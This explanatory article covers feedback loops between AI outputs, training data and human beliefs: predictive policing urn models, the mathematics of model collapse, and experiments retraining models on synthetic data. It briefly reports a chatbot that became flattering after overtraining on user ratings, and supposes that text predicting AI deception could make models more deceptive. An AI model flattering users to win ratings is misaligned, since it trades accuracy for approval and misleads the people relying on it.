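# Feedback loops between AI outputs, training data and human beliefs

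## How AI outputs reach the people and data behind later AI

A feedback loop is a process whose output changes its own later input. AI systems take part in such loops because they learn from what people write, rate and judge, and people now do some of this with AI output in front of them. For example, a chatbot's answer may be posted on a web page, remembered by the person who asked, or added to a set of example answers for a new model, and the next chatbot then learns from the page, the person or the examples. Researchers have named two bad outcomes, model collapse and lock-in. In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on model outputs lose rare content, variety or accuracy. In lock-in, a belief becomes dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts it. A feedback loop doesn't always cause either outcome, because some loops enlarge a small error but others shrink it until it disappears.

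### Predictive policing

The best-studied example is predictive policing software, which uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur. A police department sends patrols to the areas in the forecast, the patrols record the crime they come across, and the software uses those records in its next forecast. An area with many patrols therefore accumulates many records, whatever its true crime rate, and the department keeps sending patrols there.

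Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this on drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Police data for 2010 showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than outside them. A national health survey, mapped onto a synthetic population of the city, suggested that drug use was roughly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, at the time one of the largest American vendors, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed targeted policing at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and including the extra crimes in the next day's data. Predicted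 crime in the targeted squares rose steadily relative to predicted crime elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime where they spend more time, but not how much more they find.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a related pattern in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, in which a false belief prompts behaviour that makes the belief come true. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. In the Oakland case, the forecast comes true only in the data, because drug use can stay even across the city while the record of it becomes increasingly skewed. Both patterns matter for chatbots. If text predicting that AI systems will deceive people makes a model trained on it more deceptive, the prediction has helped to make itself true, as in Merton's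 example. If a flattering answer gets high ratings, the ratings improve without the answers getting better, as in the Oakland case.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop mathematically with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds coloured balls that stand for the crimes on record in each. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. The ball is then returned, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. If crime were equally common in both areas, an officer who picked an area by coin toss would eventually find that out. But the urn's long-run proportions needn't be equal, because they are a random draw from a distribution whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

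Unequal crime rates make things worse. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer ends up in B every day, with probability 1. The odds that the next ball added to the urn belongs to B are the current ratio of B balls to A balls multiplied by 11/10. Nothing offsets this advantage, so it compounds until the officer no longer visits A.

Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which don't depend on an officer being nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the runaway feedback but don't remove the error. With the same 10% and 11% in their equation, and equal weight on residents' reports and officers' discoveries, B settles at about 53.6% of the patrols, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. The error is small, but this result depends on the assumption that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubted.

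Their remedy is to discard some records. If 90% of visits go to A, the department drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. A simulation with Oakland data compared the area with the most records to the area with the second most. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model sent it 100%, while the corrected model settled near the right figure. The correction works because a police department knows where it sent its officers. Nobody has a comparable log of which chatbot influenced which web page, which is one reason the problem is harder with chatbots.

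There is less field evidence than theory. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, where officers received patrol maps from an algorithm on some days and from human analysts on others. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the three authors had co-founded PredPol, but the trial's design limits what the result can show about feedback more than this affiliation does. The forecasts relied mainly on crimes reported by the public, so arrests had little influence on later forecasts. Algorithm and analyst days also alternated at random within the same divisions, so any records the patrols did generate were pooled.

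Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) add in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after long-term use. In their simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, conventional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with high recorded crime, also produced a feedback loop. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over that period, but their bias grew faster. In some runs it grew towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. Such a loop therefore has no fixed political direction, and much depends on the records it starts with. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, no longer operates. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that it was shutting down and that its customers were moving to another company's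 platform.

### Gain

The gain of a loop is the factor by which each pass multiplies a deviation. Suppose a model's answers lean 2 points, on some scale, towards one side of a question. If the gain is 0.8, the next model leans 1.6 points and the one after it 1.28, and after ten rounds about 0.2 is left. If the gain is 1.2, the lean grows to 2.4, then 2.88, and passes 12 after ten rounds. A gain of exactly 1 preserves the existing imbalance. The urn with equal crime rates has this gain, because on average its new records repeat the proportions of the old ones. Giving residents' reports equal weight lowers the urn's gain to about a third, so a ten-point excess of patrols in one area produces an excess of only about three points in the next batch of records.

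A damped loop can still build up a large error if new error enters every round. If each round adds a 2-point lean and the gain is 0.8, so that 80% of the previous total carries over, the total runs 2, 3.6, 4.88 and so on, and settles at 10, five times the lean added each round. In general, the total settles at the lean added each round divided by one minus the gain, here 2 / (1 − 0.8).

This makes loops awkward to diagnose. Over its first rounds the damped loop with a steady push (2, 3.6, 4.88) climbs faster than the amplifying loop without one (2, 2.4, 2.88). The difference lies in the steps, which shrink from 1.6 to 1.28 in the damped loop and grow from 0.4 to 0.48 in the amplifying one. Two measurements of a rising lean therefore can't settle which kind of loop is at work, and a third helps only if the push from outside has stayed the same. The distinction has practical weight, because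 a damped loop fades once someone removes the source of the push, and an amplifying loop carries on without it. (A constant gain is of course a simplification. No lean can grow past the end of its scale.)

### Where a chatbot's outputs can return

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. In a 2025 account of its updates to ChatGPT, OpenAI described fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using ratings of its answers, called reward signals. These signals often come from preference data, which show which of several answers a person or a model judged better. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes the usual arrangement,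 in which the model produces several responses to one prompt and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The developer then tests the model and uses the results to help decide what to repair, what to release and what to train next.

Outputs of earlier models can enter at each of these stages, and there is now documentary evidence of this for several of them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data and synthetic data (training data written by a model) among the sources they must disclose.

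The longest route from AI outputs to later training data is through the public web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) used an AI-text detector on pages from the same archive and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026. It is unknown how many such pages pass the developers' quality filters.

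Synthetic data pass from one model to another without going through the public first. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. In its summary, Anthropic mentions synthetic data from Anthropic models that were never on the market.

Both companies may also train on users' conversations, including the chatbot's replies, where the user's settings or permission allow it. Anthropic may also use what people send through its rating and feedback buttons. Ratings can strongly affect a model's behavior. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed a sudden rise in flattery from its model GPT-4o to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

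Developers also pay people to write and judge answers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as listing data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data for Claude 4. An annotator who drafts with a chatbot, or who has come to like the way chatbots write, passes some of the chatbot's style on to the next model.

Evaluator models grade the outputs of other models. For example, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model responds to 1,350 pairs of requests and another grades the responses. A grader that shares the lean of the model it grades removes a chance for people to notice that lean. It therefore strengthens any other feedback loops that are operating, even though it adds no new lean itself.

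In the remaining path, AI outputs influence the beliefs of the researchers who choose what to train and test. A team that has watched a model behave in a certain way may design its next test around that behaviour, find more of it, and build the next training set accordingly. Summaries of training content list datasets, so they would not show this influence. This path is plausible but much less well documented than the others.

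For the documented paths, too, the summaries show that a path exists but give little information about how much text passes through it. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found 80 summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency* and has graded most of them. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. Neither company discloses what proportion of its training text came from models or from chats with users, so outsiders can't calculate a feedback loop's gain.

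### What closes a loop

Writers on this subject often run three claims together. One is that AI outputs influence people. Another is that the influenced material reaches the training of a later model. The last is that this material makes the later model lean further the same way than it would have leaned without it. A closed loop needs all three. (Synthetic data skip the people, so there only the claims about training remain to be shown.)

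In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe the loop mathematically as two systems whose internal states change over time, with each system's outputs serving as the other's inputs. They do not count a case as a real interaction if the user's state would be the same whatever the AI system produced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, observe that earlier studies looked mainly at AI's influence on people and neglected people's influence on AI. They also point out that developers mistakenly treat preference data as an independent source of truth, although the people who supplied it had already been talking to the model. A police department makes the same mistake when it treats its own patrol records as a neutral survey of crime.

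In the simplest case, the gain is the product of the three effects. In an invented example, a chatbot leans 10 points and its users move 3 points towards it. Their writing supplies half of the relevant training data and the other half has no lean, so the data lean 1.5 points overall. A new model that copies its data faithfully then leans 1.5 points because of its predecessor, which is a gain of 0.15. For the gain to exceed 1, at least one step has to amplify the lean. People would have to end up more extreme than the chatbot that persuaded them, or training would have to turn a mild majority in the data into near-unanimity in the answers. Even strong evidence that chatbots persuade people is therefore not enough to show a runaway loop.

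Any of the three steps can fail. Filters may keep machine-written pages out of the training data. Developers may notice a bias in a model and train against it, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the loop. Mathematics can show which assumptions push a gain above 1, as in the urn model, but not whether those assumptions hold in practice. Experiments on models give the cleanest tests of how AI outputs affect later models, because researchers control the training data and can train a second model without those outputs, though the data mixture may not resemble that of a commercial model. Experiments on people test influence, mostly in a laboratory and with an AI system that does not learn from its subjects in return. Measurements of text cover millions of writers and can show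 that a habit of language spread after a chatbot's release, but they can hardly distinguish people who have picked up the chatbot's phrasing from people who paste in its answers. A case report shows that something happened in a product with real users, and sometimes includes the company's own account of the cause, but it has no control group.

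## Mathematical models of training on a model's own outputs

In the simplest loop, which involves no people, a model learns from data and generates new data, which the next model learns from. Mathematicians usually study this loop with models much simpler than a chatbot, such as a bell curve or a weighted sum, because they can then calculate each successive model's error exactly.

### How variety disappears

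*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term model collapse, uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, as one of its examples. A normal distribution has a mean, which marks its centre, and a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The usual way to fit one to n samples is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is then the average of the samples, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that average. Each later generation fits a new curve to n samples drawn from the previous one.

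The variance fitted to n samples tends to be slightly too small. Averaging squared distances from the true mean would give the correct variance on average, but the fit uses the samples' own mean, which is closer to the samples than the true mean is. The expected variance after one fit is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) recovers this familiar bias as the first step of a more general result. Each later generation reduces the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, it halves in about 69 rounds.

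Meanwhile, the mean drifts. Each round adds a new sampling error, and earlier errors carry over with a gain of exactly 1 because new samples centre on the current mean, even if it is wrong. In expectation, the variance that the curve loses equals the squared distance that its mean has drifted. After 69 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.7 original standard deviations from where it began. In the long run, the curve narrows to a point away from the original mean.

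Statisticians can remove the bias in the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors typically shrinks. For example, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, the variance in a typical chain of models halves in about 68 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average from falling.

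Rare events can vanish much faster. Suppose that 1% of texts mention a certain disease. The probability that a sample of 100 texts never mentions it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that estimates frequencies by counting then assigns the disease a probability of zero, so neither it nor its successors ever mention it. In other chains of models, the disease appears more than once in the sample and its share rises, which keeps the average across chains at 1%. Eventually, about 99 chains in 100 lose the disease permanently, and in the remaining one every text mentions it.

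Retraining can also make typical examples of a category rarer even while a classifier still assigns many outputs to that category. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) found that after six rounds of retraining an image generator, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

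With equal crime rates, the police urn avoids such losses because it keeps its old balls.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement, where each generation's new data replaces the old, with accumulation, where it is added to the old. The paper uses linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of d known quantities. The first model learns the weights from T houses whose prices contain random noise with variance σ². It then relabels the same houses with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from the new labels.

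The first model's expected squared error, E, is σ²d / (T − d − 1). Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, had already shown that the error under replacement grows in proportion to the number of generations. The tenth model has an error of 10E, because each generation adds an error of E and the earlier errors remain. Under accumulation, the noise added in generation i affects only one i-th of the pooled data, so its effect on the weights is divided by i and its effect on the squared error by i². The total is E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E.

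Training each generation on more data isn't enough to keep the total error bounded. If generation i trains on i times as much data as the first, but all of it comes from the latest model, it adds 1/i as much error as the first generation did. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit, so after 100 generations the total is about 5.2 times the first generation's error.

In these models, accumulation limits the harm from synthetic data but gives no reason to use it. After 100 generations, the dataset is 100 times its original size, and the same number of real examples would have reduced the error to roughly E/100. A developer who kept only the first T real examples would have an error of E, which is lower than the 1.64E with accumulation. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for estimating an average.

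Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the factor π²/6 beyond linear regression, in a broad family of statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that the error also stays small for maximum-likelihood fitting in general, provided that small changes in the parameters cause only small, smooth changes in the probabilities and that the data carry enough information to tell nearby parameters apart. Each generation also needs enough examples, but the required number rises very slowly, with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

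Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost at once. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, the true data lie evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but leaves a tiny probability, about 1/(4n), for values between 2 and 3. A set of n new samples from this model has a fair chance of including at least one value in that range. The model family also includes distributions with an extremely narrow spike, and centring the spike on that stray value makes the whole dataset far more probable under the model. The second model therefore moves a noticeable share of its probability to the spike, even though the pool still contains all the real data. The construction is artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think a counterexample without such abrupt behaviour is unlikely.

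Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, describe a more practical failure in analyses that select the most relevant of several thousand variables before fitting a model. Labels written by earlier models can lower a relevant variable's ranking until it is no longer selected. More data of the same kind won't bring it back if it ranks too low under the pooled labels.

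### A small synthetic share and the dispute over definitions

A result from the same year as the accumulation bound seems to contradict it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied linear regression and concluded that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. When the dataset is large compared with the number of quantities d, the test error is approximately

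σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures the mismatch between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the true one. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

But the second term can be very small. If d = 100 and σ² and c² are both 1, the floor with 10% synthetic data is 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error doesn't fall to that level until the dataset reaches a million examples. The claim about 1% is correct as a statement about what happens as the dataset keeps growing, but the damage at a given size may be slight.

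The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the mismatch. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the mismatch c² stays fixed while the dataset grows, as if one flawed model labelled more and more data. Under accumulation, the mismatch comes from sampling noise and is about as large as E, so it shrinks if every generation gets more examples. If the synthetic share is near 1 and the mismatch is near E, the floor is also near E, which roughly agrees with the bound of 1.64E. Both analyses therefore predict that accumulation at a fixed number of examples per generation leaves an error that further rounds can't remove.

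Researchers disagree about whether accumulating data across generations prevents collapse, because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that grows without limit over the generations, which accumulation prevents. For Dohmatob and colleagues, collapse means that the error stops falling as data are added, and this can still happen with accumulation. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare the error with what the same amount of natural data would have achieved, and by this standard accumulation also leads to collapse.

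Schaeffer and colleagues' position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identified eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists most of them. They include a catastrophic rise in error, any rise in error, a departure from the usual improvement with more data, the loss of rare cases, the merging or loss of whole categories, and the appearance of outputs unlike anything in the real data. A model that no longer mentions a disease found in 1% of texts may have almost the same average error as before, so it could count as collapsed under the definition based on rare cases but not under the one based on a catastrophic rise in error. Under the strictest definition, any rise in error, nearly every use of imperfect synthetic data counts as collapse.

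### How much real data the loop needs

The accumulation models above add no real data after the first round, although people keep producing it. Turgeman and Tirer analysed the more realistic case in which every new batch mixes real and synthetic samples and the model can't distinguish them. They also used normal distributions, but in any number of dimensions. They proved that the estimates converge to the true values if and only if a certain sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the fraction of its batch that is real, multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool.

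With batches of equal size, the t-th batch makes up about 1/t of the pool. A constant real share r therefore contributes about r + r/2 + r/3 + …, which grows without limit however small r is. Even a real share that falls to zero can be enough if it falls slowly, like 1/ln t, but one that falls like 1/√t leaves a permanent error.

This guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The speed of convergence depends heavily on the mixture of real and synthetic samples, and it changes abruptly when synthetic samples become the majority. For large pools, the table gives the approximate factor by which the whole pool must grow to halve the squared error of the estimated mean.

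| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth of the pool that halves the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |
| 100% | no amount is enough |

At a synthetic share of 99%, the loop therefore avoids collapse only in a formal sense. The error can also rise before it falls. Turgeman and Tirer give an example that starts with 20 real samples and adds 10 per round. The error in this example first grows by 25% when the synthetic share is 90%, and by 62% when it is 99%.

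Amin and colleagues found the same turning point at one half when estimating the average of nearly any distribution. The consequences are worse for classification. In their example, a model learns a cut-off on a line, such as the temperature above which a machine fails, by minimising its disagreements with the labels. If the previous model put the cut-off in the wrong place and supplies more than half of the new labels, most labels between the wrong cut-off and the correct one repeat its mistake. The best fit is then the same wrong cut-off, and learning can stall permanently. Amin and colleagues also constructed algorithms that reach the right answer whatever the synthetic share, but without accounting for how much computation they would need.

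All of these calculations assume that a model samples exactly from what it has learned. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines image generators that break this assumption. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, but in practice it stops slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. This leaves a little blur in every output, even if the learning is perfect. When synthetic images go into the next training set, the blur builds up, and fine structure disappears first. Fresh real images limit the build-up but don't remove it. If they make up 10% of each generation's data, the average output eventually carries ten rounds of blur. The loop is damped, but each generation still adds blur. The paper's remedy is to stop later in each new generation so that less is added.

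### Sampling or picking the likelier answer

The way a model chooses its outputs can also distort its training data. Suppose that 60% of a set of otherwise identical examples have label A and 40% have label B. If the model samples labels in these proportions, it returns A for 60% of new examples and B for 40%, so the proportions stay the same. If it always picks the more likely label, it returns A every time, and B disappears after one generation if these outputs replace the old data.

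Picking the more likely label is right 60% of the time, while sampling is right only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who tests for accuracy will therefore prefer the method that amplifies the majority.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. In the dataset, two thirds are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor". If a model that always picks the more likely label then adds as many newly labeled photographs as the dataset already holds, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. If the model instead samples labels according to their probabilities, the share stays at 67%.

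They also derived a limit for models that reproduce their training data well. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If the bias of the model's outputs never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total bias the model adds cannot exceed δ(m + k)/m. With nine model labels for every human one, the limit is 10δ. This is the formula for a damped loop with a steady push, where δ is the bias added each round and the gain is the model's share of the new labels, which is 0.9 in this example.

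Chatbots usually do something between sampling from the model's probabilities and always picking the most likely output. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour likelier outputs. At T = 0.5, proportions of 60/40 become 69/31. If each generation's outputs replace the previous training data, the next two generations produce 84/16 and 96/4.

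Human data can counteract this drift. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with an equation in which the temperature, T, pushes the model away from the human distribution and fresh human data pull it back. The equation implies that when two outputs are equally common in human text, a small bias towards one of them grows unless the ratio of human to synthetic examples exceeds 1/T − 1. Preventing this growth requires more than one human example per synthetic example at T = 0.5, and more than one for every four synthetic examples at T = 0.8.

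For the general case, Marchi and colleagues measure the error with the Fisher-Rao metric, a distance between probability distributions. Unlike ordinary distance, it does not become misleadingly small when the probability is spread over many outputs. They prove that the loop is stable above a certain ratio of human to synthetic data. This threshold rises steeply as the rarest output gets rarer. If the rarest output has a probability of 1% and T = 1, their condition requires more than 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one.

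This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. At T = 1 and without training errors, the paper's equation leads back to the human distribution with any positive amount of human data. The theorem shows that a safe ratio exists, but it is little help in estimating how much human text a developer has to collect.

### When people choose which outputs to keep

In the models described so far, every output has the same chance of entering the next dataset. But people post the answers they like and discard the rest, and preference data record such choices directly. The main result of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is that repeated retraining on the outputs people select steers a model towards what those people prefer.

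A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. A model writes half of its answers in style A and half in style B. It produces two answers at a time, a person keeps the better one, and the next model learns only from the answers kept. When the two styles meet, people choose A 60% of the time. If A's current share is s, its next share is s + 0.2 × s(1 − s). It rises from 50% to 55% in the first round, to 89% after ten rounds and to almost 99% after twenty. Throughout, B still wins 40% of its comparisons with A. A mild majority preference has turned into near-unanimity in the answers. (While A is rare, its gain is 1.2.)

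By the same arithmetic, a model can also improve. If A stands for correct answers and B for wrong ones, people who recognise the correct answer only 60% of the time raise the share of correct answers to 89% in ten rounds. Barzilai and Shamir cite Ferbach and colleagues among several works in which even a little ground-truth feedback substantially reduces the risk of collapse. Selection brings in information from outside the model, and the loop amplifies whatever the selectors reward, whether accuracy or flattery.

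Fresh human data again limit the drift. If 10% of each generation's data come from people who use both styles equally, A's share settles at about 79%. The other style survives, but at less than half of its original share.

### Where language models depart from the mathematics

The bell curve with n = 100 exaggerates the danger of losing variance. With a billion samples per round, the variance would take almost 700 million rounds to halve, and developers have trained only a handful of generations of chatbots. Large datasets protect rare content less, because an event with a probability of one in a billion is still missing from a billion samples 37% of the time.

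A language model calculates probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, rather than by counting, and it can generalise from related text. A fact missing from one dataset is therefore not necessarily lost for good, but it may become so improbable that the model almost never mentions it, particularly at a low temperature.

The models usually assume a single chain in which each model learns from its own predecessor, but the web contains the outputs of many models. Wu and colleagues represent such a system as a network with arrows from each model to those that learn from it. They found that a model's error stays under control if everything it learns from has a direct or indirect path back to a stable source, such as natural data. Error can get out of control when a group of models train only on each other and pass their outputs on to other models. This result is more encouraging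 than the single chain, although the proofs cover standard statistical models and not chatbots.

Developers also prompt for particular kinds of synthetic examples, test computer code by running it, and filter out bad answers, all of which can make synthetic data better than the average web page. Calculations that leave out this selection may therefore overstate the damage. However, a filter that removes unusual but correct text would speed up the loss of rare content.

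The most important assumption for feedback is that real data come from a fixed source that the models don't influence. Every result about fresh human data in this section depends on it. If chatbots influence what people write, fresh human text corrects the models' errors less than the formulas predict.

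## Experiments that train models on model-written data

Simple mathematical models such as bell curves and weighted sums leave out most of what a neural network does, so researchers have also trained small neural networks on the outputs of earlier ones and measured what changed over several rounds. The results depend mostly on whether real data stay in the training set and whether anything checks the outputs before the next model learns from them.

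### The founding experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned (continued training) OPT-125m, a language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by commercial standards. The fine-tuned model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote a 64-token continuation of each block. These continuations replaced the articles as training data for the next generation. The cycle ran for nine generations, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

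"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment that fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. The models were compared by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34, and training on generated text added 20 to 28 points. The later models were clearly worse than the first, but still better than OPT-125m before any fine-tuning. The decline was more visible in the text they wrote. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

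In a second version, each generation's data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. The models in this version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole improvement. Both versions generated text with beam search, a method that tracks several continuations and outputs the most probable one. The experiment therefore combined retraining with a strong bias toward likely text, which narrows a model's output even without sampling error.

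In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues ran similar loops on images, with one generator for faces and another for handwritten digits. With only synthetic data, quality and variety both fell within five generations, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When the researchers made the generators favour typical outputs, as practitioners often do to get better-looking pictures, quality held up but variety fell faster. When each generation instead trained on 2,000 fresh real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones, the error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model had been.

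Alemohammad and colleagues also trained models on the original face photographs plus a growing pool of synthetic ones. Quality and variety fell more slowly than with synthetic images alone, and they concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same curve as an error that levels off. The curve covers too few generations to show which interpretation is right.

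In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used logic expressions such as "not (True and False)" because a computer can evaluate them, whereas natural text and images have no exact test of correctness. They trained a language model with about 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 expressions that all evaluate to True, and trained each successor from scratch. Over 50 generations, they measured variety as the average number of edits needed to turn one output into another, adjusted for length.

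| How each new dataset was built | Loss of variety after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's outputs | 100%, reached in generation 39 |
| New outputs replace 10% of the dataset | 68% |
| Equal parts original data and outputs of every earlier generation | 30% |
| Nothing discarded; additions are 90% outputs and 10% fresh real data | 22% |

Correctness, by contrast, rose. About 20% of the first model's expressions were wrong, but with only synthetic data every expression was correct by the sixth generation. The loop produced this apparent self-improvement by amplifying whichever kind of expression was more common, which in the main experiment was the correct kind. In a control experiment, Briesch and colleagues started with expressions that all evaluate to False, and the models drifted towards producing only False expressions. When they started with an equal mixture of True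 and False expressions, two of five runs drifted towards True, one drifted towards False and two stayed balanced.

Briesch and colleagues expected variety to reach zero eventually in all four regimes, but their data don't establish this for the last one. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8. According to the equation of Marchi and colleagues, stopping a small bias from growing at that temperature requires more than one human example for every four synthetic ones. Additions with 10% fresh data fall short of that ratio, while additions with 25% exceed it. With 25%, variety had fallen by only about 11% after 50 generations, which is compatible with a decline that levels off. Most of these results also come from a single run per regime.

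### Keeping the old data

In experiments accompanying the accumulation bound described earlier, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then either replaced the original stories with model-written ones or added model-written ones to them. For the smallest model, replacement raised perplexity from about 6 to 18 in ten generations. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, perplexity reached about 19,000. With accumulation, perplexity had fallen slightly by the fourth generation at both temperatures.

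Dataset size doesn't explain this difference, because perplexity still rose, though more slowly, when the purely synthetic dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. The slight improvement under accumulation is harder to interpret because those models also trained for more steps. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they may have been unusually easy for a small model to imitate.

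Accumulation was less effective in their experiment on photographs of celebrities. The error still rose, although much more slowly than when the data was replaced, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but seldom wore glasses. The models could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph they were given, so they had apparently become less likely to generate glasses rather than unable to. A test of average error could easily miss this difference.

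Training on everything ever collected also takes more compute with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey studied an alternative that needs less, in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. Performance degraded slowly, without the explosive rise in error that replacement causes. This decline is expected because real data make up a shrinking share of the pool and therefore of each sample. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes another compromise from the literature, which keeps all the real data but adds only the newest model's outputs. It avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

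*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that, as long as learning errors stay small, an error made m generations ago contributes to the current total with a weight of about (1 − α)^(2m), where α is the share of fresh data. (The 2 is there because the paper's measure of error is roughly squared.) An error from ten generations back therefore keeps about 12% of its original weight with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. In the paper's simulation of 20 generations, the outputs spread far from the true distribution with 10% fresh data, blurred but kept their structure with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

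### Checking outputs before training on them

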